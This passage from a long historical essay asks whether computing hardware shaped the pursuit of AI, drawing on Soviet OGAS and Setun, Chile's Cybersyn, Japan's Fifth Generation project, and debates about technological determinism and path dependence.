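Most commercial competitors to graphics chips specialise in the same calculations. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from August, finds that graphics chips are still the default for training because they are flexible and have the best software. Custom chips do better when a company runs the same kind of model in large volumes. They also carry considerable risk, and Tesla wound down its Dojo project in 2025. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (2025) calls attrition among makers of AI chips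 part of normal business.

A chip design from the company Groq, since taken up by Nvidia, shows the benefits and limits of such specialized chips. It keeps a model's weights on the chip itself, which avoids much of the traffic with separate memory. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) explains that this made it the fastest for a single user. But the first version could store only 230 megabytes, so holding a model with 70 billion weights, at one byte each, would take about 300 chips. The design avoids part of the von Neumann bottleneck, but it has succeeded so far by running the same neural networks faster.

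### Delay or exclusion?

Neural networks succeeded after decades on unsuitable machines, so bad hardware delayed them but did not permanently exclude them. Klinger and colleagues quote the AI researcher Joshua Tenenbaum, who takes hope from this. Backpropagation was clever mathematics that produced few results until computers were capable enough, and he thinks his own work could follow the same path in a couple of decades.

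We should be careful with this lesson, because we mostly hear about the neglected ideas that later succeeded. If a good idea was abandoned for good because the hardware didn't suit it, it would have no success for us to notice. Neural networks also depended on a small group of researchers who kept working on them while they were out of favor, and other neglected ideas may not have had such a group.

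Hardware can't explain the whole delay either. Shah and colleagues report that Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the 1989 network for reading handwritten digits with later techniques and cut its error rate by 60 percent. Missing knowledge therefore partly held neural networks back, although faster machines may have helped people acquire it. Researchers also lacked the large collections of text and images that modern networks learn from.

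Symbolic AI is a difficult case for the hardware lottery. By Hooker's own account, it suited the ordinary computers and programming languages of the time, and most of the special AI machines of the 1980s, including those of Japan's Fifth Generation project, were also suited to it. Symbolic AI still lost its lead, which shows that suitable hardware isn't enough for a method to win, though it may be necessary.

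There is also a physical reason to think that parallel chips would have arrived without video games, though perhaps some years later. For decades, as engineers made transistors smaller, each one needed proportionally less power. Saphra and colleagues explain that this trend, called Dennard scaling, broke down, and manufacturers turned to parallel processing to keep improving performance. A society without video games would have run into the same limit, and neural networks would have been an obvious use for the chips that followed.

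Physics does not determine which parallel calculations a chip should do best, however. Capsule networks are also parallel, but they did badly because programmers had put their effort into other operations. The claim about methods therefore seems right about timing and design details, but much weaker about whether neural networks would prevail over other approaches at all.

This history doesn't support the strict claim about aims, since researchers who preferred symbolic methods and those who preferred neural networks both wanted AI. It gives some support to the weaker version, because graphics chips made neural networks useful enough to sell, and money and students followed. Shah and colleagues note that Nvidia, the largest supplier of the chips, grew about thirtyfold in five years. The chips probably greatly increased the number of people who work on thinking machines, though they didn't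 create the wish for them.

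## National computing programmes in the Soviet Union, Chile and Japan

Most of the machines described so far came from laboratories and companies in the United States and Britain. The Soviet, Chilean and Japanese governments started national computing programmes with their own aims. These programmes are about as close as history comes to an experiment on whole societies. If digital computers make a society want AI, all three governments should have wanted it. Japan's did, but the Soviet and Chilean governments mainly wanted help running their economies.

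### A network for the planned economy

The Soviet Union built its first digital computers while its press ridiculed thinking machines. *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (Gerovitch, 2015) recounts that journalists began attacking cybernetics in 1950 as a capitalist scheme to replace workers with robots. Meanwhile, two state organisations were secretly competing to build a large computer for the military. The winner, Strela, was in service from 1954 and helped with the design of the hydrogen bomb. Its engineers wrote "storage" instead of "memory", and even "logical operations" was risky because it might imply that machines could think. A government could evidently want digital computers and reject thinking machines, although censorship makes it hard to know what the engineers wanted.

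The official Soviet view of cybernetics changed after Stalin died in 1953. By 1961 the Communist Party's programme listed cybernetics among the sciences crucial to building communism, and newspapers called computers "machines of communism".

Planned economies have an obvious use for computers. Planners must decide how much of everything to produce, and most products need other products. Suppose a tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal, and a tonne of coal takes 0.02 tonnes of steel for rails and tools. To have 100 tonnes of steel left over for tractors, the country must make s tonnes of steel and c tonnes of coal, where:

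s = 100 + 0.02c

c = 0.5s

The answer is about 101 tonnes of steel and 50.5 tonnes of coal. An economy with n products needs n equations, and the standard method of solving them takes roughly n³/3 multiplications. The BESM-6, one of the best Soviet computers of the late 1960s, did about a million operations a second, so it would have needed about six minutes of arithmetic for 1,000 products and about four days for 10,000. Getting honest, up-to-date figures for the equations was harder than solving them.

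In 1959 Anatoly Kitov, a colonel who specialised in military computing, proposed a network of computer centres that would serve the armed forces in wartime and the economy in peacetime. Gerovitch explains in *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union* that the military refused to mix military and civilian uses.

Viktor Glushkov, the director of the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, then developed a much larger plan, the All-State Automated System, or OGAS. A main centre in Moscow would connect to about 200 regional centres, which would connect to as many as 20,000 terminals. The state would still plan the economy instead of leaving decisions to market prices, but computer models would help it plan faster. Glushkov put the cost at about 20 billion roubles over fifteen years and expected the system to save five times as much.

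According to CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet*, Glushkov went to the Kremlin on 1 October 1970 to ask the Politburo to fund the project. Finance minister Vasily Garbuzov opposed him because the project would have come under the Central Statistical Administration and seemed to threaten his own ministry. The Politburo turned Glushkov down, and the 1971 party congress endorsed only local management systems.

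Each ministry then built its own system, incompatible with the others, and didn't share its data. Gerovitch reports that the economy's paperwork grew from about 4 billion documents a year in the early 1970s to about 800 billion in the mid-1980s, or 3,000 for every Soviet citizen. It isn't clear what counts as a document in these figures, but a factory manager needed more than 60 signatures to get permission to make a flat iron.

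In *How Not to Network a Nation*, Peters (2016) blames the Soviet failure to build a national civilian network on unregulated competition among ministries and officials. The American government, by contrast, paid researchers to collaborate on ARPANET, the internet's predecessor. In a conference paper, *The Soviet Internet*, Peters rejects technical backwardness as an explanation because the Soviet military had working networks.

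The Soviet military's networks don't show that civilians could have built one. According to Baltic Worlds' *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009), the government founded an institute in 1963 to design a computerised system for the economy, but the institute had no computer until 1967. It had to install that first computer, a slow and unreliable one, in a local high school. Its first network had two computers. When the institute's economists asked the defence ministry to share its network, officials replied that the military was getting all the money it wanted and the economists nothing: "If we cooperate, neither of us will get any money." Rivalry between institutions probably explains such refusals, but they also left civilian planners without the equipment or experience for anything as large as OGAS.

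American officials took Soviet cybernetics more seriously than the Politburo did. In October 1962 Arthur Schlesinger, an assistant to President Kennedy, warned that the Soviet Union might have industries run by "self-teaching computers" by 1970. Kennedy's science adviser set up a panel to investigate, and Herbert Simon, a co-creator of the Logic Theorist, took part. The panel dismissed the CIA's fears. Simon later wrote that if it had called the Soviet project dangerous, American AI research would have had all the money it could use for years.

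From 1963 the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, funded AI at MIT so generously that Marvin Minsky recalled not having to choose between projects. The timing doesn't prove that fear of Soviet cybernetics prompted this funding, but military money explains the growth of American AI in the 1960s at least as well as the kind of computer researchers used.

### A ternary computer and a copied one

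Soviet engineers also built a ternary computer, Setun, which Nikolai Brusentsov's team at Moscow State University completed in 1958. Its digits had three possible values, −1, 0 and 1, instead of the usual two. Each place was worth three times the place to its right, so Setun represented 5 as 9 − 3 − 1, or (1, −1, −1). Reversing the sign of every digit gave −5, so negative numbers needed no special treatment.

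Ternary also looks economical on paper. One rough measure of how much hardware a machine needs is the number of digits multiplied by the number of values each digit can take. To represent every whole number below a million, a binary machine needs 20 digits, which gives a total of 40. A ternary machine needs 13 digits, for a total of 39, and a decimal machine needs 6, for a total of 60. Setun lost ternary's small advantage over binary because it used two magnetic cores for each ternary digit. Those two cores could have stored two binary digits, and therefore four values instead of three.

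Soviet industry made about fifty Setun ternary computers before production stopped in 1965, and Brusentsov later blamed hostile officials. Even if he was right, we can learn little about AI from this case. People could program Setun and copy its data exactly, as with any digital computer, so the Soviet Union would have had much the same reasons to pursue AI if it had widely adopted ternary machines instead of binary ones.

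The decision to copy IBM had much larger effects. By the mid-1960s, Soviet designers had produced several families of computers that could not run one another's programs. IBM's System/360, announced in 1964, was a range of small and large machines that all ran the same software. In 1966 Soviet planners ordered a study of a similar range, called Ryad ("row") and later the Unified System.

V. K. Levin, who led the study, gives his account in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)*. Many Soviet designers still believed in their own machines, and the leading computer institute doubted that System/360 was a good design. But in January 1967 an expert commission decided to reproduce a foreign machine's structure exactly, so that the copy could run its software. Levin says that nobody in the Soviet Union was seriously trying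 to write comparable operating systems and databases.

Officials also considered French, British and West German partners. The French offered no workable plan, and the Soviet government did not provide the foreign currency for British or German licences in time. System/360 had the best documentation, and ordinary Soviet bookshops already sold translations of some IBM manuals. Levin dates the final choice to the end of 1969. The idea may be older, since Holland (1974) reports in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3* that a senior official of the Soviet Academy of Sciences leaked it about ten years before.

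Increasing returns therefore applied even across a trade embargo. The programs and manuals IBM had written for its Western customers made its design the most attractive one for a country where it was not allowed to sell computers.

Historians disagree about whether the Soviet Union had a better option. *How IBM Won* (Bodrova and Kalinov, 2025) concludes that the authorities ignored other proposals from leading scientists. But *Production of Computing Technology in USSR* (Bodrova, Kalinov and Krasivskaya, 2026) finds that the drafters of the government's decree of 30 December 1967 planned new factories and institutes alongside the purchase of foreign designs. Contrary to what earlier historians had thought, they did not intend to wind down Soviet production.

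The results were poor at first. In 1968 the United States made 22 times as many computers as the Soviet Union and was 65 times ahead in computing power. About 10,000 people worked on the Unified System, 6,000 of them in the Soviet Union and the rest in allied countries. In 1971 Soviet factories were supposed to make 20 of the R-20 model but made 5. It cost one and a half times as much as the Minsk-32, an older and faster Soviet computer. Foreign software had been the main reason for copying IBM, yet the radio ministry delivered machines without any. At least six R-20s that customers received in 1972 stood unused.

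Production later improved, and the Soviet bloc made more than 15,000 of these machines. Levin defends a decision he helped to make, and his critics can't show what the same money would have achieved with a Soviet design. Like light-water reactors in France, copying IBM may have been a sensible choice among options that earlier decisions had made worse. Because of this copying, Soviet computing after the late 1960s is no longer an independent comparison with American computing.

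### Soviet research on learning

While officials argued about networks and mainframes, small groups of Soviet scientists worked on machines that learn. One group was at Glushkov's institute in Kiev, where Alexey Ivakhnenko developed the *group method of data handling* in the 1960s.

Suppose an engineer has ten measurements from a factory and wants to predict the quality of its product. For each of the 45 possible pairs of measurements, the program fits a simple formula to part of the data and tests it on the rest. It keeps the ten best formulas and treats their predictions as ten new measurements. It repeats this process, layer after layer, until the error on the test data stops falling. In 1971 Ivakhnenko described a network of this kind with eight layers. Since the program finishes each layer before starting the next, it doesn't need backpropagation. It also splits the work into many small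 calculations, which must have helped on Soviet computers.

Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, of the Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow, studied when a rule that fits known examples will also work on new ones. They found that this depends on how flexible the set of possible rules is.

Three dots on paper that don't lie in a row can be coloured black or white in eight ways, and in every case a straight line can separate the black dots from the white. Four dots have sixteen colourings, and wherever the dots lie, a straight line will fail for at least one of them. For example, no line works if the dots form a square with two opposite corners black and the other two white. Straight lines on a plane therefore have what is now called a *VC dimension* of 3. A set of rules with a higher VC dimension can fit more patterns, including accidental ones, so it needs more examples before we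 can trust it.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis began publishing this theory in 1968. After Vapnik moved to the United States around 1990, he and his colleagues at Bell Labs built on his Soviet work to create the support vector machine, a leading machine learning method until deep networks displaced it.

Other Soviet researchers worked on chess. A Moscow program beat one from Stanford University in a match that ended in 1967, and a Soviet program, Kaissa, won the first world computer chess championship in 1974.

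None of this work was part of the plan to manage the economy, so a government's main aim for its computers doesn't determine what all its researchers want. But the work wasn't fully independent, since Soviet scientists knew about Rosenblatt's perceptron and chess programmers everywhere had read Shannon.

### Cybersyn

Salvador Allende became president of Chile in November 1970 and began a peaceful transition to socialism. By the end of 1971, his government had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 other companies and was struggling to keep track of them. *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (Medina, 2006) describes how Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at the state development agency, asked the British consultant Stafford Beer for help. Beer, who applied cybernetics to management, agreed to direct a project that became known as Cybersyn.

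American companies had installed fewer than 50 computers in Chile by 1968, and the government could spare time on only one for Cybersyn. The team first used an IBM System/360, but results took more than 48 hours, so they moved to a less busy Burroughs computer. The factories had no computers of their own for the project and sent their figures to Santiago by telex, a system for exchanging typed messages.

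Engineers visited each factory and chose about five figures to monitor, such as output, raw materials or the share of workers absent. A program on the central computer discarded normal values and detected trends and exceptions. If a shoe factory usually made between 950 and 1,050 pairs a day, for example, the program would discard a report of 1,010, but a report of 800 would trigger a warning to the factory's manager. If the manager hadn't solved the problem after an agreed time, the warning would go to the committee for that industry, and then to higher officials if necessary. Beer called the choice of these delays "designing freedom", because a longer delay gave the factory more time without outside intervention.

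The team also worked on a simulation of the Chilean economy, which remained experimental. They built an operations room with seven chairs facing screens on the walls, but it was never regularly used.

The warnings didn't work as Beer had intended. Isaquino Benadof, who headed the Chilean programming team, told Medina that his office sent results straight to the development agency without first notifying the factory managers. Factories could report only once a day, and the team had trouble getting them to do even that.

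The telex network was more successful. In October 1972 about 40,000 truck drivers went on strike against the government, and shopkeepers and professionals joined them. Officials used the network to exchange about 2,000 messages a day and to direct 200 trucks whose drivers were still loyal. After the strike, the government received daily reports with figures only a few days old, whereas economic statistics had previously taken about six months. By May 1973 Cybersyn included, to some degree, more than a quarter of the nationalised industries, and these earned half of the sector's revenue. The armed forces overthrew Allende on 11 September 1973 and later dismantled the operations room.

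Cybersyn's most useful part was a set of telex machines, which needed no computer, and Chile's few computers were ordinary American ones. Cybersyn is therefore a good example of a political aim shaping a technology, but weak evidence that a computing paradigm can do so.

Chile's Project Cybersyn isn't a clear example of a safer technology either. Allende and Beer wanted workers to help run their factories, but most workers never heard of the system, and some engineers dealt only with managers. During the strike, the network helped the government against its opponents. In 1973 the repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa asked Beer to build similar systems, and he warned that people could turn parts of his invention into "instruments of oppression".

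### Japan's Fifth Generation

Unlike the Soviet Union and Chile, Japan made AI the official purpose of a government computing programme. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project in 1982 and set up an institute, ICOT, to run it. The project cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). Its planners believed that future computers would mainly draw conclusions from stored knowledge. They chose logic programming to do this and parallel machines to make it fast.

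In logic programming, the programmer writes facts and rules, and the computer looks for a way to derive the answer. For example:

- Aiko is a parent of Ben.
- Ben is a parent of Chie.
- X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z.

To find Chie's grandparent, the computer looks for a parent of Chie and finds Ben, then looks for a parent of Ben and finds Aiko. If one path fails, it goes back and tries another. A large program may have thousands of paths, which many processors could explore at the same time.

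But the number of possible paths can grow much faster than the number of processors. ICOT's parallel language, KL1, limited this growth by making the computer commit to one applicable rule and discard the others. Programmers who wanted a full search had to write it themselves, so KL1 lacked part of what had made logic programming attractive.

ICOT's engineers built five models of parallel inference machine, the largest with 512 processors, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum. ICOT's programs analysed legal cases, compared proteins and helped settle some open problems in algebra. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) praised the "enormous gains" from parallel processing and the use of logic to design both machines and software. He had spent his career on automated reasoning, so he was a sympathetic judge. Few customers wanted the machines. The main project ended in 1992,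 and a follow-on lasted until 1995.

Ordinary processors overtook ICOT's machines for much the same reason that they overtook the neural-network chips of around 1990. From the mid-1980s, ordinary processors became roughly 50 percent faster each year, so a special processor that started out ten times faster would have lost its lead in less than six years.

Programmers also learned to translate logic programs into efficient instructions for ordinary processors, which made special hardware less useful. The follow-on project itself did this for the language KL1 with its KLIC software, which let KL1 programs run on standard Unix computers, according to KubeDojo's *The Japanese Threat*.

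Faster machines would probably not have made the project's approach to AI succeed, because people still had to write down the facts and rules, and this was slow and difficult for most everyday knowledge.

In 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima of the Japanese broadcaster NHK's laboratories published the *neocognitron*, a layered neural network for recognising images and an ancestor of the networks that later transformed the field. Japan therefore already had an early version of a successful method when its government funded a different one that failed. The government's choice looks like a mistake only in hindsight, because no computer of 1982 could have trained a modern neural network.

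Fear of a foreign programme again led the United States to fund AI. In 1983 ARPA, by then renamed DARPA, began the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly in response to Japan's programme, and spent about $1 billion on it over ten years.

### The same kind of computer, different aims

| | OGAS | Cybersyn | Fifth Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Plan and manage the Soviet economy | Manage nationalised industry | Build computers for AI |
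| Machines | A planned national network of digital computers | Telex machines and one American mainframe | Parallel digital computers for logic programs |
| Scale | About 20 billion roubles requested | More than 100 industries connected by May 1973 | ¥54 billion spent |
| What people built | Separate, incompatible systems in the ministries | A working telex network and an unfinished control system | Five parallel models and their software |
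| Why it ended | Ministries competed and the Politburo refused the money | Military coup | Little demand, and ordinary processors caught up |

These cases count against the strict claim about aims. All three governments relied on digital computers but wanted different things from them, mostly for political and economic reasons. The socialist governments of the Soviet Union and Chile wanted to manage state-owned industry, while Japan's trade ministry wanted its computer makers to lead a new market.

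The evidence supports the weaker claim somewhat better. AI research appeared in both the Soviet Union and Japan, under very different institutions, once scientists had digital computers. Chile had little AI research, but it had too few computers to do much, whatever its government wanted.

The Soviet Union, Chile and Japan all had digital computers, so these cases can't show what a society without digital computers would have done. If the three countries pursued different technologies, that would show only that their shared computing paradigm didn't decide the outcome by itself.

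The three national programmes also borrowed from abroad, mainly from the United States. The Soviet Union reproduced IBM's computers, and Chile rented time on American ones through a state agency. Japanese manufacturers had built up their industry partly by making IBM-compatible computers, although the logic programming Japan adopted came from France and Britain. Scientists in all three countries read American work on cybernetics or AI. Some of the AI research that appeared in several countries may therefore have spread from the first country to pursue it.

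Of the three countries, Japan came closest to having a different kind of computer, since its parallel machines worked quite differently from the standard ones of the 1980s. But its government decided to pursue AI first and then paid engineers to design computers for that purpose. The claim that a society's computing paradigm decides which technologies it pursues requires the computers to have influenced the decision to pursue AI.

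## Would another history have reached the same technologies?

AI research appeared in the Soviet Union and Japan as well as in the United States. Soviet and Japanese scientists may have followed the American example, or they might have pursued AI anyway, as technological determinists would expect. If the determinists are right, a society that started with another kind of computer would still have switched to digital machines eventually and built AI on them.

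Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, state this view about as strongly as anyone has. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can only delay the water's arrival at the bottom. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends with a job advertisement. They therefore have an interest in persuading engineers that refusing to help would change nothing, though their evidence may still be good.

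### Inventing the same thing twice

In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminium, by dissolving its oxide in a molten mineral and passing a current through it. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany first ran their jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Barnett and colleagues conclude from such cases that an invention follows quickly once the things it depends on exist. As a further example, they estimate that enough computing power to train a large language model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

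The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had made a similar argument in 1922. According to *What Technology Wants* (Kelly, 2010), they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for parallel discoveries between 1420 and 1901. For example, at least six men claimed to have been the first to run a railway on electricity. Ogburn and Thomas suggested that the electric railway was inevitable once the railway and the electric motor existed.

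Their question assumes that the railway and the motor already exist, and the GPT-4 example likewise assumes the chips. The example also supports the claim about methods, because if the model arrived two years after the necessary computing power, the hardware largely determined when it arrived. Determinists can agree with Hooker that machines determine which methods succeed, and can even accept the claim about aims. But they deny that a society could have avoided digital computers for long.

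Some evidence supports that denial. Kelly notes that Konrad Zuse had a working programmable binary computer in Germany in 1941, developed without contact with the American work, and that people in Britain and the United States overlooked it for decades. Digital computing therefore began independently at least twice. But Zuse and the Americans used the same mathematics and similar electrical parts, and both worked in industrial countries that needed a lot of calculation. Because their surroundings were so similar, we can't learn much from them about a society with very different ones.

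### The general idea and the particular machine

Kelly, a technology writer, thinks that only the general idea of an invention is inevitable. Twenty-three people invented incandescent light bulbs before Edison, and their bulbs differed in shape, filament and voltage. During the Second World War, six isolated teams of physicists in four countries found the same formula for calculating whether a nuclear chain reaction will sustain itself. They wrote it differently and made different assumptions. Four of the teams treated it as mere theory, while the other two used it in their experiments, and one of those two went on to build the bomb.

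The inventor Daniel Hillis described to Kelly how competitors drop out along the way. Perhaps 10,000 people think of a possibility, and at each later stage about one in ten continues:

| Stage | People left |
|---|---|
| Sees that something might be possible | 10,000 |
| Imagines how to do it | 1,000 |
| Works out the details | 100 |
| Gets a device to work reliably | 10 |
| Persuades the world to adopt it | 1 |

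The figures are rough, but the pattern helps us judge the argument about AI. If the general idea is a machine that thinks, and neural networks on graphics chips are one form of it, Kelly's view implies that AI is hard to avoid but its methods are open. A society's computing paradigm would then decide how it pursues AI, but not whether it does.

But this depends on what counts as the general idea. It could instead be a machine that spares people mental work, with AI as just one form of it, like calculators, databases and simulators. Kelly has no rule for choosing between these descriptions, and a determinist can usually rescue a prediction by making it more general.

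On his blog, The Technium, Kelly also distinguishes two meanings of "inevitable". Someone will eventually build one of almost anything, including jetpacks and underwater homes, but few inventions work well enough for most people to want them. Torres Quevedo's chess automaton makes a game-playing machine inevitable in the trivial sense that somebody built one. People who worry about AI worry about large-scale adoption, which is much harder to predict from a list of inventors.

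### The inventions nobody made

A list of repeated inventions can't include anything that people could have invented but didn't. Statistics can give some idea of how much might be missing. The psychologist Dean Simonton combined Ogburn and Thomas's list with several others to get 1,546 cases, then counted how many had two inventors, how many had three, and so on. Kelly reports that the counts followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern produced by rare events that happen independently of one another.

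If each possible invention has an average of *m* independent inventors in some period, the Poisson formula gives the share with exactly *k* inventors:

share = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

By this formula, inventions with three inventors should be m/3 times as common as inventions with two. Suppose a list has one triple for every three pairs. Then m is 1. If the list has as many triples as pairs, m is 3. For 1,000 possible inventions, the formula predicts:

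| Independent inventors | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When m = 1 | 368 | 368 | 184 | 61 | 19 |
| When m = 3 | 50 | 149 | 224 | 224 | 353 |

If possible inventions averaged one inventor each, historians could list 264 that were made more than once, while another 368 were never made. So frequent repetition is compatible with many missed opportunities.

The calculation is crude, since some inventions are much easier than others. Lists also leave out people who gave up after someone else published first. The sociologist Robert Merton thought this was so common that every discovery with a single discoverer would have had others if the news had not spread. If he was right, the true average is higher than the lists indicate, and people missed fewer discoveries.

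An invention missed in one period can also still be made later. With m = 1 and the same effort in every period, the number still missing falls from 368 to 135 after a second period and to about 7 after a fifth. Under these assumptions, chance mostly delays inventions. But the effort has to continue, and, as with analog computers, engineers often stop looking for another solution once they have one that works, so the evidence of repeated invention is weakest where lock-in is strongest.

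### Civilisations without contact

Inventors in 1886 could read the same journals, so isolated civilisations make a better test. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, its people had developed separately from Europeans for more than 10,000 years. Yet Barnett and colleagues point out that the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigated farmland, rectangular street grids, money, a concept of zero, tax collectors and hereditary nobles.

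Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, answers that the Aztecs knew about the wheel but put it only on toys. Some historians say they had no carts because they lacked large animals to pull them. Drago replies that people could have pushed carts or wheelbarrows. He too has a commercial interest, as a co-founder of Workshop Labs, which builds AI meant to support people instead of replacing them.

The lack of draft animals probably explains more about why the Aztecs had no carts than Drago allows, but his wheelbarrow example is a good one. People in Europe had used wheels for thousands of years before wheelbarrows became common there in the Middle Ages. Evidently, people can have all the parts of a cheap, useful invention and still not use it for a very long time. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that societies develop the same technologies in roughly the same order, even if the Aztecs would eventually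 have built carts.

Drago's other examples are of lost knowledge. Greek craftsmen built a geared analog computer for astronomy in the second century BC, and nobody built anything as complicated again until at least the fourteenth century. Builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for almost two thousand years. Both look more like long interruptions than like cases of a society reaching different technologies, but an interruption of 1,500 years would matter a great deal to anyone worried about AI.

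Kelly offers statistics to support convergence. The archaeologist John Troeng had listed 53 prehistoric inventions that arose separately in Africa, in western Eurasia, and in east Asia and Australia. With a statistician, Kelly compared the order in which the inventions appeared in each region. On a scale where 1 means an identical order, the similarity was 0.93 for these three regions and 0.85 with the Americas included. Some of this agreement is unavoidable, because nobody can make an axe without a blade or cloth without thread. Kelly says that other patterns have no obvious reason, such as rock art always coming before sewing.

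Troeng's list includes only inventions that arose in all three regions, so it can show that they arrived in a similar order but not that the regions invented the same things. The Americas are a better test of that because Troeng didn't require an invention to have appeared there. Only 22 of the 53 inventions (42 percent) did. Archaeologists may have missed some of the others there, but that share is still low for a list of the inventions most likely to recur.

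### How many good inventions are there?

The economist Matt Clancy takes a position between Mechanize and its critics. His *Are Technologies Inevitable?* starts from a thought experiment by the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who imagined rewinding the history of life and letting it run again. Gould thought the result would be completely different each time. Clancy asks whether the same is true of technology.

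His case for strong path dependence begins with the number of possible inventions. New technologies often combine older ones, and a hundred components make 4,950 possible pairs, 161,700 groups of three and about 3.9 million groups of four. People can try only a small and rather haphazard selection of these combinations. A few of the ideas they find get an early lead, often by luck, and then attract more money and researchers, as in Arthur's model.

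However, most combinations are useless, and inventors, unlike evolution, can foresee that and rule some of them out without building them. Nature's regularities are also the same everywhere, and people can probably discover them by many routes.

The disagreement therefore depends largely on how many useful inventions are within reach. Suppose two societies each find 100 of them at random. If there are 10,000 to find, the societies should have about 100 × 100 / 10,000 = 1 in common. If there are 125, they should have about 80 in common. Frequent simultaneous invention suggests that the number is small, but inventors with the same education and customers don't search at random. They look in the same places, so they would make many of the same discoveries even if there were thousands of useful inventions elsewhere.

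Clancy concludes that people can greatly influence the timing, order and details of technologies, but that the major kinds will probably appear eventually. The household refrigerator is a small example. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* attributes the success of electric refrigerators over gas-burning ones to the influence of the electric power industry. If gas refrigerators had succeeded instead, people would have used a different machine to keep their food cold.

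Some economists have gone further and modelled an industrial revolution as unavoidable. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* describes models in which people randomly combine the objects around them and keep whatever is useful. Progress is slow for a very long time, then becomes very fast once there are enough objects to combine. If these models are right, some society was bound to industrialise. But they don't specify which machines it would build, so we can't infer from them whether it would build AI.

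### Competition and restraint

Even if people can invent many different things, competition may decide which ones survive. Suppose one country adopts a technology that lets its economy grow by 5 percent a year while its neighbour's grows by 2 percent. If the two economies start out equal, the first will be more than four times as large after fifty years. The richer country can then buy more weapons, and its companies can undersell the neighbour's. The neighbour either adopts the technology or loses influence, whatever its people would have preferred.

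The political scientist Allan Dafoe described this mechanism in 2015 as "military-economic adaptationism". On his account, economic and military competition pushes societies towards certain technologies, and the effect is easier to see over large areas and long periods than in a single laboratory. This makes determinism more plausible, because it allows that inventors can choose freely even though some of their choices won't last.

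Competition selects only among the options that people have developed, so if nobody has built a competitive alternative to digital computers, it will favour digital computers even if a better alternative was possible. Competitive selection also works less well when competitors can make an agreement and check that everyone is keeping it, and they can get better at both.

Barnett and colleagues admit that societies sometimes refuse a technology. They attribute restrictions on nuclear power to the availability of other energy sources, and limit their claim to technologies that bring quick, overwhelming advantages. Drago objects that this limit makes the claim impossible to refute, because determinists call a technology decisive if people develop it and not decisive if they don't.

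The complaint is fair unless somebody judges the advantage beforehand. Governments did so with nuclear weapons, the determinists' own example, whose power they understood from 1945. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that as many as 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Sixty-three years later, nine do. Treaties, alliances and the difficulty of making the fuel evidently held many countries back, but nobody stopped the weapons from being built or persuaded all their owners to give them up.

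Human cloning is the clearest case of societies refusing a technology. Scientists produced Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1996 and have since cloned many other mammals, but there is no credible evidence that anyone has cloned a person. Many countries ban it. Barnett and colleagues call cloning a genuine counterexample but note that any competitive advantage would take decades to appear. Someone who cloned a brilliant physicist, for example, would wait at least twenty years to find out whether the clone liked physics. Cloning shows that societies can leave a feasible technology alone when the rewards are distant. It is a weak precedent for AI because AI developers can sell their work within months.

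The United States gave up its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, and an international treaty banned such weapons in 1972. Neither step followed a defeat, so this was real restraint by a major power during an arms race. But American leaders believed they were giving up little, because they already had nuclear weapons and saw little military need for biological ones. The Soviet Union thought it could cheat. It signed the treaty and secretly expanded its own programme, and other countries could not check its compliance because the treaty provided for no inspections.

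Bans also last longer when the knowledge is hard to carry. Barnett and colleagues cite Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, which smugglers evaded in the early 19th century, and American restrictions on encryption, which collapsed in the 1990s as software spread over the internet. China, by contrast, kept silk-making from the Mediterranean world until the sixth century, when smugglers took silkworm eggs to Byzantium. A trained AI model is as easy to copy as encryption software, but training a leading one takes a data centre, which is hard to hide.

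Drago's best examples involve speeding up a technology. Governments subsidised solar power when it was much more expensive than coal, and rising production then made it competitive, so it kept growing. The Apollo programme got people to the Moon long before there was any commercial reason to go, but the last crew left in 1972 and nobody has landed there since. A government can develop a technology sooner than the market would, but people may drop it when the subsidy ends.

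Single decisions can matter even more. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was false. If he and his superiors had treated it as real, a nuclear war might have ended AI research. People's decisions can therefore change the future of technology. But Petrov's decision affected whether industrial society would survive, and we have no reason to think from it that the survivors of a war would have chosen different technologies.

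### Path dependence in car patents

Most of these cases concern a single invention, so it is hard to tell from them how strong path dependence is. Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) measured it across an entire industry in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*. They compared "clean" patents, for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles, with "dirty" patents, for petrol and diesel engines. To leave out minor inventions, they counted only those patented in the United States, Europe and Japan. This left 6,419 clean and 18,652 dirty inventions from 1978 to 2005, by 2,427 companies and 996 individuals.

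For each patent holder, they estimated how the number of new clean patents depended on:

- the price of fuel, including tax, in earlier years
- the holder's own earlier clean and dirty patents
- other inventors' clean and dirty patents in the countries where the holder's inventors worked

They did the same for dirty patents. They also allowed for lasting differences between companies and for events that affected every company in the same year. If innovation is path dependent, past dirty patents should increase new dirty patents more than they increase new clean ones, and the reverse should hold for past clean patents.

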